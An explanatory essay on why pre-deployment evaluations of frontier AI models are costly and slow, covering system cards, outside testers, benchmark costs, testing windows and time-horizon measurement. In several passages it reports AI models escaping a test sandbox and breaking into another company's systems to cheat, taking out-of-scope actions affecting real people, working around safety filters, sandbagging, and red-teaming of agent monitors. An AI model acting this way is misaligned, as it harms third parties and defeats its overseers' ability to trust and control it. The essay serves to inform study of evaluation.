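# Why a full pre-deployment evaluation of a frontier AI model costs so much, and what automation can replace

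## What does a full pre-deployment evaluation consist of?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Before releasing one, the developer tests what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and whether the measures against misuse hold up. Outside organisations sometimes test it too. Together, these tests make up the pre-deployment evaluation, and developers usually publish the results in a long document called a system card. A recent example is the American company Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released on 22 September 2026.

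Developers test for danger because the skills that make a model useful can also do harm. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the owner repair it or help a stranger exploit it. They test before release because some releases are irreversible. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a company that hosts its own model can still tighten filters, cut off a user or shut the system down. But once a company publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, anyone can copy and alter them, and the company cannot take them back. Developers now also have legal reasons to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers to a compliance framework covering California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

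### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best, including dangerous things. A tester might give the model a program with a known security flaw and check whether it can write working code to exploit it. A behavioural evaluation measures what a model tends to do. The tester might set an impossible task and check whether the model reports failure or falsely claims success. A safeguard evaluation measures the barriers between users and harmful help, such as trained refusals or filters that scan requests and answers. The tester sends requests that the safeguard should stop, disguises some of them, and counts how many get through.

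Good results on one kind of test imply little about the others. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, separates danger from misalignment, meaning a model's failure to behave as its developers and users intended. An obedient model can do great damage if its user is malicious, and a fairly harmless one can break rules while trying to be helpful. The two problems can also occur together, and a test of capability can expose misalignment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test of cybersecurity capabilities had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

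Testers also need more than one version of the model. Developers keep a helpful-only version, with little or no refusal training, so that refusals don't interfere with capability tests. To test safeguards, testers need the product as customers will receive it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards, Fable for general use and Mythos for vetted customers. Anthropic used Mythos for tests where underlying capability mattered and Fable for tests where the ordinary user's experience mattered.

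### How a test result leads to a safeguard

The large developers have safety frameworks that set out in advance how they will respond to a worrying result. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Zhang describes these as nested if-then commitments, in which the company applies stated safeguards if a model's measured capability crosses a stated threshold. Some frameworks require a fixed set of measures at that point, while in others the developer reassesses the risk with safeguards in place before deciding whether it can release the model.

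Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A sufficiently alarming result can prevent a model's public release. Zhang cites an earlier Mythos model, which Anthropic withheld because of its cyber capabilities.

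Turning scores into a verdict takes more judgement than applying an if-then rule. Anthropic's case on CB-2 rested largely on a comparison with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed from it only modestly and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. If the comparison is inconclusive, testers can test for a particular skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique. If they find no bottleneck left, they can simulate a long stretch of the harmful project from end to end.

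Comparing a model with the last one can miss a large change that builds up over several modest steps. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November card, agreed with the company's decision on CB-2 but called its threshold assessments "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

### The parts of the Opus 5.5 evaluation

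| Part | Question | Main kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Could the model help someone make a known weapon, or replace the experts needed for a new one? | Capability |
| AI research | Could it replace AI researchers or greatly speed up their work? | Capability |
| Cyber | Can it find and exploit weaknesses in software, and do the safeguards stop misuse? | Capability and safeguard |
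| Safeguards and harmlessness | Does it decline harmful requests without turning away harmless ones? | Safeguard and behavioural |
| Agent safety | When it acts through tools, does it refuse malicious jobs and ignore planted instructions? | Safeguard and behavioural |
| Alignment | Does it deceive people, exceed its instructions or act against their wishes? | Behavioural |
| Outside testing | What do people who do not work for the developer find? | Varies |

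Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be equal to or slightly better than Mythos 5.1 at AI research, but still far from able to substitute for its scientists and engineers. The company's internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development over a sustained period. In cyber testing, the model matched or beat both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every evaluation in the card, but there was no indication that it could develop novel offensive capabilities. In response to these cyber results, Anthropic temporarily widened the safety margin on its filters while it worked on reducing the number of harmless requests they block by mistake. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a trick that gets a user past the safeguards).

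The harmlessness results were mixed. The new model gave safe answers to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. A single overall safety score would have hidden these differences, which is partly why evaluators run so many separate tests.

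An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps, for instance to edit code or operate a computer. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks (those with both defensive and offensive uses) more often than any other model in the comparison, and it refused malicious requests least often. Both findings probably reflect a lower tendency to refuse, which benefits honest and dishonest users alike. This part of the card also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation that Anthropic reported.

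To test alignment, Anthropic relies heavily on an automated behavioural audit that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model to date on this audit. The company had also widened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. The alignment part of the Mythos 5.1 card also covers monitoring of the model's use inside the company, a review of training data, analysis of the model's internal workings, and tests of whether it could evade oversight if it tried. That part fills about fifty of the card's 210 or so pages, more than any other. The card also has parts on general skills, such as coding and mathematics, and on the model's welfare.

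### Methods for testing misuse

Zhang identifies three main methods of evaluating a model for weapons and cyberattack risks. In an automated test, software gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the results. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model as an adversary would, following up whatever looks promising. A human uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Automated tests run quickly but often give an incomplete picture, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The two methods that involve people take longer but give better evidence about what would happen outside the test.

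These methods also rest on different assumptions about the attacker. An automated test usually has no human user, a red-teaming session has a skilled one, and an uplift trial has whomever the researchers recruit. This matters because the same model can pose very different levels of risk depending on who uses it. CSIS compares an actor's existing money, training, materials and equipment to a partly built ladder, to which the model adds some of the missing rungs. Instructions for enriching uranium do little for someone without centrifuges, but a state laboratory may lack only the advice the model can supply.

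An exercise with expert teams shows what people add to the evidence. The teams wrote reports on biological problems with a model's help, and graders estimated how long the same work would have taken without it. The estimate was 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 and 15 for November's Mythos 5.2, according to the passages of the later card that Mowshowitz reproduces. But no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the grading also revealed persistent failures of judgement in the model's work. A test that measured only time saved would have missed these weaknesses and suggested a fast-growing danger.

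### Why a low score reassures less than a high score alarms

If a model scores 20% on a hard biology test, it may lack the knowledge, but it may also have refused some of the questions or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The testers may also have fallen short on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, by using poor prompts or leaving out a tool that a real attacker would have. Only a lack of knowledge would be reassuring, and testers can't tell from the score alone which explanation is true. A high score leaves much less room for doubt because the model has produced the right answers, and even one success is enough to show that an ability exists.

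The machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but cannot demonstrate safety. Zhang, who quotes him, adds that in the same month, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

High scores also need interpretation. Test questions sometimes leak into training data, and a good written answer doesn't show that someone could use it to build a working weapon. On a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test's targets were simulated people and the test appeared saturated (so easy that it can't distinguish between strong models).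 Those objections are fair, but they would also have made a low score on the same test less reassuring.

### Who does the testing

The developer runs most of the evaluations itself, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It has the helpful-only versions, the training records and the people who built the model, which are advantages in evaluating it, but it also has a commercial interest in selling the model.

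Private outside bodies provide a partial check. Anthropic named two for Opus 5.5: Frontier Design, and METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Its evidence included five tasks, which it ran over ten business days through the interface that customers' software uses. METR did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold, and it did not assess the model's alignment in its summary. Anthropic reports that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion about AI research, which gives that conclusion some support but is not an independent ruling on the threshold. Other arrangements give outside assessors more access, such as embedded evaluators, whose access is close to an employee's.

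Government institutes are the last kind of evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyber skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This test came after the model's release, but outside findings like these inform later decisions. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing the recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

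### What makes an evaluation rigorous

Judging whether a cheaper or more automated evaluation is just as rigorous requires a standard of rigour. Rigour has four parts, and an evaluation needs all of them.

A test must measure what it is meant to measure. The influence campaign with simulated targets may not, because a simulated person may be easier or harder to persuade than a real one.

A full evaluation must cover the relevant risks. Even excellent biology tests don't measure whether a model will delete a customer's files, and new abilities can create risks that existing tests don't cover. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model that gains an ability such as computer use may need separate assessment even if its scores on older tests are unremarkable.

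The results must be precise enough to support the decision. Opus 5.5 scored slightly below Opus 5 on election integrity, but within the margin of error, so the difference may be noise. Rare behaviour is harder to measure. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, then 3,000 independent runs have only about a 26% chance of catching it even once (1 − 0.9999^3,000 ≈ 0.26). Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses (0.01%).

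Finally, someone free to report bad news must judge the results. The Forum recommends that companies separate the people who assess a model from those who develop it. Outside evaluators may not be fully independent either. METR drafted its summary on Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. METR disclosed this at the top of its report, which at least lets readers decide how much weight to give the summary.

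## How much money, staff and time does it take?

No frontier developer appears to have published the full cost of a single pre-deployment evaluation. One reason may be that no single organisation pays for all of it. METR, for example, is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, but it makes heavy use of free tokens that they provide. (Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies measure and charge for model use.) METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that it also takes no payment for its assessments. When METR tests a model before release, its donors cover the salaries and the developer gives up computing capacity that it could have sold, so neither side has to calculate the total cost.

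The public figures cover only parts of a full evaluation, and most come from projects that were not pre-deployment tests. They still give a sense of scale, as long as each figure is presented with the work it covers.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The most informative figures come from METR's investigation of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems. In October 2026, METR disclosed that in six days the work had used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for requests that software sends directly to a model. METR estimated that a rigorous two-month version would cost more than $10 million. Neither figure includes salaries.

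The volume of records probably explains part of the cost. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and the investigators used an AI model to help read the transcripts. Access was also a problem. METR had planned to spend two days on site, but the data it first received had gaps, and OpenAI invited it back twice to look at more data and run more experiments.

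The length of the work explains only part of the difference between the two sums. Spending $400,000 over six days comes to about $67,000 a day, while spending $10 million over two months, or roughly 43 working days, comes to about $233,000 a day. METR's rigorous version would last about seven times as long and cost at least 25 times as much, so it would spend over three times as much on computing per day.

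These figures don't carry over directly to a release test, because an investigator reconstructs what models have already done, while a release tester mostly creates new situations and observes the results. But both have to run agents for long periods and then work out what the agents did, which uses much of the computing. A narrow release test, such as the five tasks METR ran on Opus 5.5, may cost far less than $400,000. A developer's whole evaluation, which includes expert red teams and human uplift trials as well as computing, could plausibly cost more than $10 million.

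### The price of running benchmarks

The cost of running benchmarks, the standard form of automated test, is better documented. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project by Kapoor and colleagues, tests AI agents on benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, where a run is one attempt by one agent at one task.

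The cost of such an exercise is a simple product:

cost = models × tasks × repeats × cost per run

Dividing $40,000 by 21,730 runs gives an average of about $1.84 a run. Dividing the runs among nine models gives about 2,414 tasks for each. The leaderboard's bill was therefore:

9 × 2,414 × 1 × $1.84 ≈ $40,000

That pays for a single attempt at each task. Because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time, Hugging Face suggests eight attempts for a statistically credible result:

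9 × 2,414 × 8 × $1.84 ≈ $320,000

Testing one new model would cost a ninth of this, or about $35,500. That is probably too low for a frontier model, since the average includes cheap ones. In Hugging Face's comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10, a 150-fold difference.

Benchmarks also vary widely in cost. The figures below, from Hugging Face in April 2026, show the cost of running one agent through each full benchmark once.

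| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 reported software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answers general questions using tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 machine-learning papers | About $9,500 |

The last two cost more because the agent has to do long pieces of real work, often with its own expensive hardware. In MLE-Bench, each attempt at a competition takes 24 hours on a graphics processor, so a single pass uses 1,800 processor-hours, on top of the cost of running the model. Many tests of dangerous capabilities are closer to these two benchmarks than to a set of short questions.

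When a strong model replaces human graders, scoring a test can cost more than running it. In PaperBench, an attempt at one paper costs about $400 in model use, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading with a small model, o3-mini, costs $66 a paper, or $1,320 in total. Grading with the larger o1 costs about $830 a paper and would cost $16,600 for the whole benchmark, about twice as much as running it.

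However, a high cost doesn't show that a test was thorough. On a benchmark of web tasks, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 to run and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%.

These prices cover running existing tests, but not writing the tasks or measuring how well people do on them. METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering problems, costs $140 to $840 to run once. For the human comparison, though, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, or up to 568 hours of skilled work.

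These costs are a much greater burden for university groups than for the companies that build frontier models. A $10,000 benchmark is a negligible expense for a company that has spent $50 million to $100 million on training a model. For a university group, a single GAIA run can exceed a graduate student's annual travel budget, and comparing six models on PaperBench, with three attempts each, would cost over $150,000. Hugging Face worries that reliable testing will become confined to the companies that build the models because few others can afford it. If that happened, independence would suffer more than the other three parts of rigour.

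### Staff and budgets

METR, one of the better-funded outside evaluators, raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. This money has to pay for research on what agents can do, studies of companies' monitoring, incident investigations and much else, possibly over several years. A $10 million investigation would use about a seventh of it, unless the developer supplied the tokens free. METR lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff.

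The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't depend on donors. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it describes its staff, built up since November 2023, as "one of the largest safety evaluation teams globally". AISI also gives money to METR, so the two budgets overlap slightly.

Team sizes are a poor guide to what one assessment takes, but METR has described the labour behind a few of its projects. In early 2026, one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic, attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. If everyone worked full time, the exercises took three and six person-weeks respectively. Each examined only one kind of safeguard.

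METR did far more work to answer a broader question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which it studied from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the staffing as the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for just over eleven weeks. That is about 28 person-weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and the use of AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment in mid-October, so the arrangement also required desks, laptops and time from Anthropic's own staff.

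Salaries can still be the smaller part of the cost. Even if each evaluator cost $500,000 a year, a deliberately high figure, the 28 person-weeks would come to about $270,000, which is less than METR's API credits for six days at OpenAI. Replacing evaluators with AI models would therefore not necessarily make an evaluation cheap.

### The labour behind the Frontier Risk Report

METR's largest published assessment is its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, in which it examined whether AI agents inside the leading companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR has not published the total hours or cost, but its *Progress Report* (2026) lists what went into the assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR ran four of its own benchmarks and two from elsewhere, and gave the agents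 eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. It also collected reports of past incidents, some of which the companies had shared privately, and drew on a METR researcher's three weeks inside Anthropic.

Ajeya Cotra, who ran METR's comparison of four companies, called it a "multi-month multi-stakeholder process" in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026). Each company had to agree to take part and supply its models and information before METR could compare them, and the price of a test run does not include the labour this took.

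METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) may also offer a way to spread costs. It assesses companies instead of single models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a release was coming. One deep assessment could then support several releases by a company that puts out a new model every couple of months. METR thinks this is a more promising way to assess misalignment than a fresh study of each model at launch. The risk is that a model released just after an assessment might differ from its predecessors in an important way.

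### How long outside testers get

Before a release, evaluators usually lack time more than money. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists only the access periods that developers and testers have made public. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors. The table shows a selection, with METR's test of Opus 5.5 added at the end.

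| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
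| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Some entries in the table give how long a tester had access, and others give how long it spent working. For instance, METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release but evaluated it for three. Even with this uncertainty, the table shows no steady move towards longer tests. METR's ten business days with Opus 5.5 were about as long as its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten months earlier, and shorter than its three weeks with GPT-5.

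Short testing windows affect what testers are willing to conclude. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Fewer outside organisations therefore reached a verdict on Opus 4.6 than had access to it.

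The EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) sets a longer standard. Companies that sign it agree to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example, rather than a fixed minimum, for most of the serious risks it covers and most evaluation methods. The right length can vary with the risk and with how new the method is. The same provision applies to independent outside evaluators, and also asks for adequate staff, engineering support and computing, including enough computing to repeat runs.

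Ten business days is half the suggested 20, and three working days is less than a sixth. Even the longest test in the table, METR's evaluation of GPT-5, took only about 15 business days. This doesn't prove that any company broke the Code, because a tester who reuses a method from the last model can work faster than one who starts from nothing, and some models need no outside evaluation if the developer can show that they are as safe as an earlier one.

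### Why money can't always buy back time

If a developer gives its testers a bigger budget instead of more time, they can speed up some of the work. With enough computing power, a tester can run hundreds of agents at once. More money reduces other delays only slowly or not at all.

One of these is the rate limit, which caps how many requests a tester can send in a given time. Developers set rate limits because outside testers, their own researchers and their customers may all share the same computers. Suppose a tester wants eight attempts at each of the leaderboard's 2,414 tasks, each attempt takes two hours, and the limit allows 50 at once. The 19,312 runs would take about 772 hours, or 32 days. A window of ten business days has fewer than 300 hours, even counting the weekend in between, so the tester would have to drop more than half of the runs, however much money it had.

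Long tasks also limit how quickly an evaluation can finish. If a single attempt takes 24 hours, as in MLE-Bench, running more attempts in parallel won't shorten any of them. Testers who find a fault in the scaffold on the second day have to fix it and wait another day to see whether the fix worked, so a short testing window allows only a few corrections. The problem grows as models improve, because testers need longer tasks to find out what the models can do.

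Developers may also keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so outsiders often test a checkpoint, a version saved before the model is finished. UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 only seven days before the model's release, and METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released. Testers can start early on a version that may still change, or wait for the final one and have almost no time to test it, and a larger budget doesn't get them the final version sooner.

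Specialists are also hard to hire at short notice. The EU Code suggests that a qualified evaluator might have a doctorate or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, a published and recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. Under the Code, companies that search early and still can't find a suitable outside evaluator may go ahead without one, but they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. Large companies have more people to call on. miclchen notes that Microsoft put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 for several weeks, but Microsoft is also OpenAI's largest investor, so its team didn't add much independence.

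Experts whose work touches on classified weapons knowledge may also need a security clearance, and evaluators can't control how long a government takes to grant one. Private evaluators face similar but smaller checks, since a developer has good reason to ask how they will protect an unreleased model. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier that year and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes that they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that sets up its security and agreements well before a launch can start work when the model arrives, but it must also pay for people and systems between evaluations.

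### Why testing early is expensive

Cottier (2025) argues in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that waiting a year to run the most expensive tests would defeat their purpose, even though the price of using AI falls quickly.

Cottier's argument combines two trends. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tend to do better on many tasks when the user spends more on running them. A new model may therefore reach its best performance only at a cost that few users would pay. Meanwhile, the price of reaching any given level of performance drops fast. Cottier cites a nine-fold to 900-fold fall each year in the cost of reaching a certain benchmark score, such as GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions. A result that costs $1,000 today would cost about $111 in a year at the slowest rate and little more than $1 at the fastest.

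An expensive test today therefore shows what many people will soon be able to do cheaply. If a model needs $9,000 of computing to find a serious software flaw, few criminals will bother. A year later, the same attack would cost $1,000 at even the slowest of Cottier's rates. A developer that had tested the model only at an ordinary user's budget would have missed this ability and had less time to strengthen its safeguards or tell the people who maintain the software. Cottier estimated that thorough and timely testing might cost on the order of millions of dollars a year.

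The range of these numbers is enormous, and Cottier was unsure whether prices would keep falling so fast. The price of answering science questions may also fall at a different rate from the price of a cyberattack. The first trend has exceptions too. Hugging Face notes that setting models to reason harder lowered their accuracy in most runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Spending more on a test will reveal more only if the testers know how to use the extra computing.

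Cottier's conclusion doesn't depend on the extreme figures, though. Even if prices fell only three-fold a year, an ability that was too expensive for most attackers at release could become affordable to them while the model, or an equally capable but cheaper one, was still in use. Falling prices alone won't reduce the cost of evaluation either. They make last year's tests cheaper to repeat, but each new frontier model may have abilities that show up only in longer, more expensive runs, and these are the most important ones to find before deployment.

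## Why are dangerous-capability tests slow to build?

An evaluator can often run a finished automated test on a new model within a few days. Building the test takes far longer, because its designers have to connect a score to a real-world harm, such as a model helping a criminal with little technical training shut down a hospital's records system, and they need people who understand that harm at nearly every stage.

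### From a threat to a score

The designers first state the harm precisely: who the attacker is, what skills and equipment they already have, and how much damage would count. The AI Security Institute calls this risk modelling and argues that testers can't turn scores into an assessment of risk without it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and notes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. If the attacker is a novice, the test prompts should sound like a novice's, and the institute suggests taking them from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems.

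Next, the designers split the attack into steps, such as getting into the hospital's network, gaining wider permissions and reaching the records. They focus on the steps that stop most would-be attackers today, since help with the easy ones adds little danger. They usually need more than one task, because a low score on one step is weak evidence about the rest. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly across areas of cybersecurity.

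Designers can't test a model's dangerous capabilities on a real hospital, so they write proxy tasks, which are harmless but should be hard for the same reasons as the real thing. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a common form, the tester hides a piece of text in a computer system and the model has to retrieve it. Engineers then build the environment, a simulated network with its own machines, accounts and software. If the network is too simple, success there is weak evidence that the model could attack a real one. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that the field is testing only "the most bare bones fundamentals" and is very far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. He also described models trying to escape from their test systems, so engineers have to make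 the network both more realistic and more tightly sealed.

Scoring a capture-the-flag challenge is easy, because software can compare the model's answer with the hidden text. For open-ended questions, experts write a rubric, a list of what a correct answer must contain, and an AI grader applies it. The AI Security Institute calibrates these graders against scores from human experts. The hard part is writing a question that is open-ended enough to need a substantive answer but still has a clear correct one.

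Even then, a test can contain mistakes that nobody notices until models have run it many times. When METR revised the set of tasks behind its best-known measurements, it removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). These tasks generally had confusing instructions, scoring that a model could easily exploit, or scoring errors. METR had already published results using the original set, almost a third of which it had to fix or remove.

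Test tasks can also leak into training data. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the suite, have public solutions by METR's own account. Private tasks avoid this, but the designers have to write them from scratch and keep them secret.

### How METR measures difficulty in human time

If a model passes 60% of the finished tasks, the designers still need to know whether those tasks were hard. One way to find out is to collect human baselines, which are records of how people perform on the same tasks. The designers must decide whom to recruit, how long to give them, whether they may use the internet and how to reward good work. Each choice can change the comparison. For example, if the designers recruit students, a model that beats them may still be no help to a professional.

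METR uses the time that skilled people need as its measure of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first times people with relevant expertise and averages their successful attempts at each task. It then gives the same tasks to the model and records how often it succeeds. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write the curve is:

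p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50% for any b. If the horizon is five hours and b is 1, for simplicity, the model would complete about 80% of tasks that take people an hour and a quarter, and about 20% of tasks that take them 20 hours. The five hours refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and the model can't be relied on to complete every shorter task.

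The curve treats every doubling of human time as an equal increase in difficulty for the model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that it fails between about two and 30 minutes of human time, where tasks hardly get harder for AI. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

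The original suite had 66 tasks that take people a few seconds, 97 tasks from HCAST and the seven research problems of RE-Bench. HCAST required the most human labour. METR recruited 140 engineers, who made 563 attempts, and METR's 2025 paper on HCAST puts the total at more than 1,500 hours. Witkin reports that METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for finishing quickly and successfully. At those rates, 1,500 hours would cost $75,000 to $150,000 before bonuses. For the time-horizon study, METR used 286 successful attempts, or about three for each of the 97 tasks.

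That is a modest sum next to the computing bills of a large evaluation, but it rises quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose METR wanted three successful attempts at a 40-hour task, and half of all attempts failed after the full 40 hours. It would have to pay for six attempts, or 240 hours, which would cost $24,000 at $100 an hour. Thirty such tasks would cost $720,000. Thirty month-long tasks would cost almost $2.9 million, and few skilled engineers can spend a month on an exercise they may not finish. Hiring more people wouldn't make a month-long baseline any shorter. If an evaluator started one when the new model arrived, the developer would probably release the model before anyone finished.

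Unsurprisingly, METR has fewer measurements for long tasks, where it needs them most. In January 2026, its suite contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. It relied on estimates for the other 26.

### The dispute over the human baselines

Witkin argues that METR overestimates how long its tasks take people, and that its time horizons therefore overstate what models can do. METR recruited its engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and many had little experience with the kind of task they were given. They also earned more by taking longer, and only some could expect a bonus for speed. On short tasks, they spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On problems from METR's own software, METR found that the engineers who maintained it were five to 18 times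 faster than the recruits.

Kwa and colleagues answered part of this objection in their original paper. They wrote that "even if the absolute measurements are off by a factor of 10", in under a decade the trend still leads to agents that can do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. If all the human task times are too long by the same proportion, the line moves down but its slope stays the same. With horizons doubling every seven months, a tenfold error would delay any milestone by about 23 months (3.3 doublings).

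Witkin replies that the errors probably aren't uniform. Experts may save far more time on a long task than on a short one, in which case METR has overstated the growth of the horizons as well as their level. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), gives the trend some support. It allowed for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis also could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time too.

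METR's reply is fairly convincing for forecasting but weaker for a release decision. A developer needs to know whether the model can do a particular dangerous thing now, and a twofold error could put the model on the wrong side of a threshold. The uncertainty also matters less when testers compare two models on the same tasks, because both scores contain the same errors in estimated human completion time.

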